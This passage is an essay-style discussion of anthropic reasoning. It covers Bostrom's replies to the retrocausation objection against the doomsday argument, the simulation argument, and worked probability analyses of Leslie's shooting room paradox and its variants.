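It is still odd that Adam's expectation of a deer depends on his own decision. Bostrom replies that the decision is a sign of the deer and does not cause it, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. The comparison shows that a sign need not be a cause. But a drop in air pressure causes both the barometer reading and the rain, while nothing similar links Adam's intention with the deer. Bostrom has explained why no one need believe in magic, but the intention is a sign of anything only under self-sampling, the rule in dispute.

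### A world government and gamma-ray bursts

Bostrom excuses the rule's failure in the Adam and Eve case, as he does in the Cro-Magnon case, because people so early in history are in a very unusual position. People might actually be able to carry out his next case.

In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, an all-powerful world government called UN++ learns in 2100 that a series of gamma-ray bursts may soon damage human settlements. Each burst has a 90% probability of happening. The government resolves that for every burst that happens, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by a large factor. If that factor is 1,000 and there is one possible burst, self-sampling reduces its probability from 90% to about 0.9%. With ten possible bursts, the probability that none will happen rises from one in ten billion to about 91%. The plan would be hard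 to carry out, since ten bursts would require the government to multiply the total by 10³⁰, and Bostrom doubts that a plan covering many bursts would be feasible.

People today can work towards such a government, but Bostrom denies that this gives them the power to prevent gamma-ray bursts, even if they have reason to believe that a run of failed bursts would follow its plan. A person can think the bursts will probably fail if UN++ adopts the plan, and still deny that they would have failed if UN++ had adopted it. People have excellent grounds for thinking that nobody will ever adopt the plan. If nobody does, the bursts would not have failed even if someone had tried it.

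This works for people who expect the plan to remain hypothetical, but not for the officials of a UN++ that has adopted it. Bostrom accepts that if such a government certainly existed and would certainly follow through, and if there were no extraterrestrials, self-sampling would imply that its officials should expect no bursts. He also considers whether adopting the plan would be rational. It would be if the official chooses whichever act would be the best news, as in non-causal decision theories, and the bursts are bad enough. If the official counts only what an act causes, the answer depends on the theory of causation. On a theory that treats a long enough run of coincidences as causation, the decision would be evidence of whether UN++ had the power. The official would then have reason to do whatever they had initially guessed they would do.

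The condition about extraterrestrials matters because, as Bostrom shows in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the doomsday shift disappears if a person knows that there are many other civilisations and what proportion of them stay small. If a million civilisations will each contain 200 billion people and another million will each contain 200 trillion, most people live in the large ones. Before someone takes their rank into account, they should therefore think that their own civilisation is probably large. A low rank then favours a small civilisation by the same factor, so they return to their ordinary estimate.

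The same calculation applies to Eve. If she knew that a million other planets each had their own first couple, and that half of those couples would have a child, her probability of conceiving would go back to one half. Her confidence that she will not conceive therefore depends on her belief that nobody lives on other planets. No one supposes that people on other planets could affect Eve's fertility, so Bostrom is right that the rule concerns credences and not influence. But it is also hard to believe that evidence about life on other planets should change how likely she thinks she is to conceive.

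Bostrom's arguments succeed against the charge of retrocausation as Eckhardt states it, because someone can accept self-sampling without thinking that any later event has influenced an earlier one. But his arguments do not make the credences of Eve, Joe or UN++ reasonable, and Bostrom himself calls the results for Adam, Eve and Joe "deeply counterintuitive". He suggests that a modified form of self-sampling may be the remedy, and acknowledges that this could also undo the doomsday argument. For example, Eve's probability of conceiving would stay at one half if she excluded from her reference class any descendants who know they are not among the first two humans. People today could similarly exclude people in the distant future from their own reference class.

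### The simulation argument

Eckhardt extends the charge of retrocausation to Bostrom's simulation argument. According to that argument, if advanced civilisations run very many computer simulations of people like their ancestors, then most people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we should think that we probably are too. The number of simulations seems to depend on what our descendants choose, so Eckhardt objects that their choices would affect the probability that we are simulated now. The charge is weaker here than against the doomsday argument. A simulation's builders start it before anyone in it experiences anything, so the cause comes before the effect as usual, and nothing built later will put a person who isn't simulated into a simulation. As with the doomsday argument, Eckhardt can still dispute whether people should reason as if they were random members of a group that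 may include people in their own future.

Haggstrom writes in his review of the book that Eckhardt discusses earlier work mainly to set the stage for his own answers. That earlier work included the distinction between credence and chance, which Bostrom had used against the appearance of backward causation more than ten years before, in his paper on Adam and Eve. Bostrom also thanks Eckhardt in that paper for their discussions.

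## The shooting room as a test case

Eckhardt and Leslie also disagreed about the shooting room, a dice game that Leslie invented. An executioner brings ten people into a room and rolls two dice. On a double six, everyone in the room dies and the game ends. On any other roll they go free, and the executioner rolls again for 100 new people, then for 1,000, and so on until a double six comes up. In the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's version, a madman kidnaps the groups. In *Doomsday and the Dice Room Murders*, Van Horn (2015) reads that version as a model of human extinction.

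The chance of a double six is 1/36, so each player seems to have a 35/36 chance of leaving alive. But whenever the game ends, the last group far outnumbers all the earlier ones combined. If the double six comes on the third roll, 1,110 people have entered the room and 1,000 of them have died. The proportion who die is never below 90%. A player therefore seems to have equally good reasons to expect to survive and to expect to die.

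### Fixed and unfixed dice

Leslie thought the answer depended on whether the dice are deterministic. In a 1992 paper, which Martin Randall quotes in the blog post *Snake Eyes Paradox*, he suggested that a player's panic should vanish if even a demon who knew everything could not predict the roll. In *The End of the World* (1996), he held that players should expect to survive if the dice are indeterministic and to die if the outcome is already fixed. On this view, a player can reason like someone drawing from a full urn only if the outcome is fixed, because only then is there already a fact about how many people will enter the room.

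Eckhardt replied in 1997 that a player should be 35/36 confident of surviving in both cases. A comparison of two executioners supports him. One uses a quantum device, while the other rolled all the dice last week and now opens a sealed envelope for each group. With either executioner, someone who plays once in each of many games will survive about 35 times in 36, and at least 90% of the people in any finished game will have died. Neither figure depends on whether the dice are deterministic, so determinism cannot be the reason to prefer one figure to the other.

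The proportion of entrants who die can also change without affecting any player's risk. Suppose that after the game an angel brings in a million people for everyone who died, and lets them all leave unharmed. Almost everyone who enters the room then survives. If players should base their confidence on the proportion of all entrants who die, someone waiting for the dice should feel safer because of the angel's plans, even though those plans don't affect the dice. A defender could leave the angel's guests out of the reference class because they never face a roll, but would then need a reason to include people whom the executioner has not yet called and may never call.

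### The betting crowd

In Eckhardt's version, the betting crowd, nobody dies. Each player bets $100 at even money that the dice will not show a double six, and the house recruits a new, larger group for each roll until it wins. If it wins on the third roll, it has paid $11,000 to the first 110 players and takes $100,000 from the last 1,000. The house profits from every finished game, although each player had a 35 in 36 chance of winning.

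Eckhardt resolves this by following one player through many games. Someone who joins hundreds of separate games, betting once in each, will lose about one bet in 36. The house wins without changing the dice by raising the stakes after each loss, like a roulette gambler who doubles the bet after every loss. Such a gambler needs unlimited money to be sure of coming out ahead, and the house also needs an unlimited supply of customers.

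Eckhardt sees the same mistake in the shooting room and in doomsday reasoning. A player argues that most players lose, so they will probably lose too. A defender of the doomsday argument says that most humans are not among the very earliest, so they probably are not either. Both treat one person as a random draw from a group whose size depends on future events.

In *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, Bartha and Hitchcock (1999) explain when the proportion of people who meet a given fate should match each person's chance of it. The outcomes must be independent, and the decision to stop must not depend on the results so far. The shooting room breaks both conditions, since everyone in a group shares one roll and the game stops as soon as a group loses. Drug trials can break the second condition, because researchers may have an ethical duty to stop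 a trial early if the treatment looks harmful.

### A game with two groups

The conflict is easier to examine if the game has a limit. Suppose that the executioner has only 110 people to call, ten in the first group and 100 in the second, and that the game ends after the second roll whatever happens. The second group enters only if the first survives, so:

Expected entrants = 10 + (35/36 × 100), or about 107.2.

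Expected deaths = (1/36 × 10) + (35/36 × 1/36 × 100), or about 2.98.

The second number is exactly 1/36 of the first, because each group's expected deaths are 1/36 of its expected size. In the betting version, the house would lose about $10,100 a game on average.

The 90% rule fails here because the game can end with nobody dead, which happens about 94.5% of the time. Raising the limit makes such a game rarer but also much larger. With a limit of 500 groups, the chance that everyone survives is less than one in a million, but that outcome involves so many people that it accounts for about 97% of the expected number of entrants. Someone who learns only that the executioner has called them should therefore think they are probably in a game where nobody dies.

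This calculation counts people, and a follower of the self-sampling assumption would count differently. They would first give each possible game its ordinary chance, and only then treat themselves as a random player within it. In the game with two groups, this makes a player's probability of dying:

(1/36 × 1) + (35/1,296 × 100/110) = about 5.2%.

That is nearly twice 1/36. As the limit rises, the figure climbs past 90%, because each game counts equally and almost every game ends in a death. A player who set betting odds by these figures would lose money over many games, since only one player in 36 dies in the long run.

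### When there is no limit

In Leslie's original game, the expected number of people in each group is about 9.7 times the expected number in the one before. The total expected numbers of entrants and deaths are therefore both infinite, so dividing one by the other no longer gives an answer.

Bartha and Hitchcock imagine that George has entered the room, and that his mother, Tracy, later hears that the game has ended. George knows that only a double six can kill him, so he puts his risk at 1/36. Tracy knows that 90% of the players in a finished game have died, so she puts his risk at 90%. But both were already certain that the game would end, so it is hard to see what Tracy could learn from hearing that it has.

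To make the problem exact, they suppose that everyone in an infinite population has a draft number, which sets the order in which the executioner calls people. The groups now contain 1, 9, 90 and 900 people, and so on, so the running totals are powers of ten. Standard probability theory requires countable additivity, which means that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. George therefore cannot consider each number equally likely to be his. If each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero, and if each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite. He must think that early numbers are more probable than sufficiently late ones.

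With any such prior, George and Tracy should both say 1/36. Reeves and Ivanhoe (2023), in *The Snake Eyes Paradox*, give a short proof. If George has a number that puts him in a particular group, and the game gets that far, he dies only if that group's roll is a double six. So:

P(George dies, given that he plays) = the sum over all groups of P(he is in that group, given that he plays) × 1/36 = 1/36.

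For example, suppose George is equally likely to have any number from 1 to 1,000, which covers the first four groups. If he played, the probability is about 96.9% that the game went on beyond the fourth group, in which case he survived. The 90% rule applies to him only in the other 3.1% of cases, so his probability of being shot is 90% of 3.1%, or 1/36. Tracy's mistake is to apply the 90% rule to every game that might have included George.

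This supports Eckhardt's 1/36, but not everything he said about the game. He thought that players are wrong to see themselves as typical before they have lost, but may do so once the games are over. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* objects that a player could then be sure of holding a 90% credence later while holding 1/36 now. That violates the Reflection principle, which says roughly that if you know what you will reasonably believe tomorrow, you should believe it today. With a countably additive prior, a player's future credences average 1/36, so the violation disappears.

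But if everyone in the pool shares such a prior, a bookmaker can guarantee that they lose money as a group. Suppose each of 10,000 people gives a 1% probability to being in the second group, which has nine places. The bookmaker offers each of them a bet that wins 99 cents if they are in that group and loses one cent if they are not. Each person considers the bet fair, yet together they are certain to lose at least $91.

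Bartha and Hitchcock were also dissatisfied with a prior that favours early numbers, since George has no information about his number. They built a second model that gives up countable additivity and assigns every number the same infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary positive number. In this model George and Tracy are both right. Once George learns that he is playing, the probability that the game will ever end falls from 1 to 5/162, or about 3%. If Tracy then hears the very surprising news that it has ended, her credence that George is dead rises from 1/36 to 90%.

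*Unbounded Expectations* finds a new paradox in this result. In the model, George has a probability of only 1/360 of being in the last group to survive, the one just before the double six. By the ordinary chances of the dice, that probability should be 35/36 × 1/36, or about 2.7%. If George survives, he would therefore have to think that the next roll has only a 1/350 chance of being a double six. It is hard to see why he should accept the known chance for his own roll but not for the next one.

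The same paper attributes the problem to the infinite expected number of players. It describes a "Brutal Room" in which players win only on a double six. The groups grow as before, but most games end immediately, and the expected number of players is only about 1.35. A player about to bet has a credence of 1/36 in winning. At a meeting of all the players afterwards, a player has a 13/18 probability of being alone, in which case they have lost. Otherwise they should give a probability of 1/10 to having won. Their overall credence in having won is therefore 5/18 × 1/10 = 1/36, the same as before the bet. The paper expresses doubt that the infinite game has any fully satisfying solution. This matters little for human survival, since the Earth will not support a population that grows tenfold for ever.

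### The Snake Eyes market

Daniel Reeves revived the problem in a version where the groups double in size, from 1 to 2 to 4, and snakes devour the first group to roll a pair of ones. Just over half the players in a finished game die, but Reeves and Ivanhoe put a player's probability of dying at 1/36. Reeves opened a market on the question at the prediction site Manifold. It drew 200 traders and resolved in favour of 1/36, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

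Randall argued for the other side. Under self-sampling, a player's probability of dying is about 52%. Self-indication gives more weight to games with more players, and because these weights grow without limit, Randall could find no definite answer under it. Both assumptions have strange consequences for someone waiting in the room. Under self-indication, the player should expect that the dice have already missed snake eyes an unimaginable number of times, but can treat the next roll as normal. Under self-sampling, the player can expect an ordinary past, but should think that fair dice have about an even probability of coming up snake eyes on the next roll.

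In the discussion below *Snake Eyes Paradox*, one commenter proposed that a player's probability of losing depends on when they hear that they have been chosen. It is 1/36 if they hear before their roll and about a half if they hear only after the whole game. This resembles Eckhardt's position and has the same weakness. In a game with a limit, someone who hears afterwards only that they played still has a 1/36 probability of having lost. The probability rises to about a half only if they also hear that the game ended in snake eyes.

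Another exchange concerned two players who meet after the game, neither knowing their own result. Each might put their own risk at 1/36 and the other's at one half, although they have the same evidence. Leslie had offered a different thought experiment to show that chances can depend on the observer in this paradoxical way. According to an abstract in Bostrom's *Preprint archive*, he argued that Leslie's thought experiment rests on an ambiguity, and that self-sampling, the assumption behind the doomsday argument, does not produce such paradoxes in a very wide range of cases. Even if self-sampling is consistent in those cases, it can still give the wrong probability for a roll of the dice.

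### When the risk is unknown

Players in the shooting room know their risk on each roll, whereas nobody knows the risk of human extinction in the coming century. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, accepted 1/36 as the risk in the original game and called the game an explicit counterexample to the doomsday argument. But he noted Leslie's reply that people do not in fact have such knowledge. Hanson thought the doomsday argument might still have some force for people who do not know the risk.

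He therefore proposed a variant in which players don't know the rule. In Leslie's terms, there is a 50% probability that they die only on a double six, and otherwise they die on any double (a 1/6 chance). Hanson thought that players who could not see how many others were in the room should lean towards the safer rule, but that seeing the number would produce the bias Leslie expected. Hanson left the details for readers to work out.

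Suppose that the groups contain 10, 100, 1,000 people and so on, and that you find yourself in the fifth. If you had a fixed place in the queue, you are there because the first four groups survived. The probability of that is (35/36)⁴, or 0.893, under the safer rule and (5/6)⁴, or 0.482, under the other. Therefore:

P(safer rule, given group 5) = 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.482) = about 65%.

Your risk on the coming roll falls from 9.7%, the average of the two rules, to about 7.6%. Eliezer Yudkowsky at first objected that the number of people in the room was irrelevant to the odds. He conceded the point in *Re: Doomsday argument & Shooting Room* (1996), since a large crowd is evidence that earlier groups survived.

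Now suppose that you treat yourself as a random player from the whole game. You need the probability that such a player is in group 5. If the game ends with that group, about 90% of all players are in it. If it ends one group later, about 9% are, then 0.9%, and so on. Weight each of these fractions by the chance that the game ends there. With p as the chance of death on each roll, they add up to approximately:

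P(group 5) = 0.9 × p × (1 − p)⁴ / (1 − (1 − p)/10).

This comes to 0.0247 for the safer rule and 0.0789 for the other. With equal priors:

P(safer rule, given group 5) = 0.0247 / (0.0247 + 0.0789) = about 24%.

So the same evidence raises the probability of the safer rule to 65% in the first calculation and lowers it to 24% in the second. Only the second produces the bias Leslie expected. The first uses only the four rolls that have already happened, while the second also counts the people the executioner would call later, because under the safer rule the game is likely to continue, and most of its players would then be in groups after yours.

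Applied to human history, the first approach gives a birth rank the same probability for every total large enough to include it. Humanity's survival so far is then evidence for a lower risk, and people not yet born make no difference. The second approach gives the doomsday shift. Hanson's variant does not by itself prove the second approach wrong, since the rule is unknown and a player has to reason about it somehow.

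But the second approach also makes you about 91% sure that the game will end with your own group, although under either rule the coming roll has at most one chance in six of killing you. Leslie could avoid this by saying that the dice are indeterministic and that players should therefore not treat themselves as random. He would then also have to give up the 24%, which depends on players treating themselves as random. And if human survival depends on events that are not yet determined, he would have to give up the doomsday shift as well.
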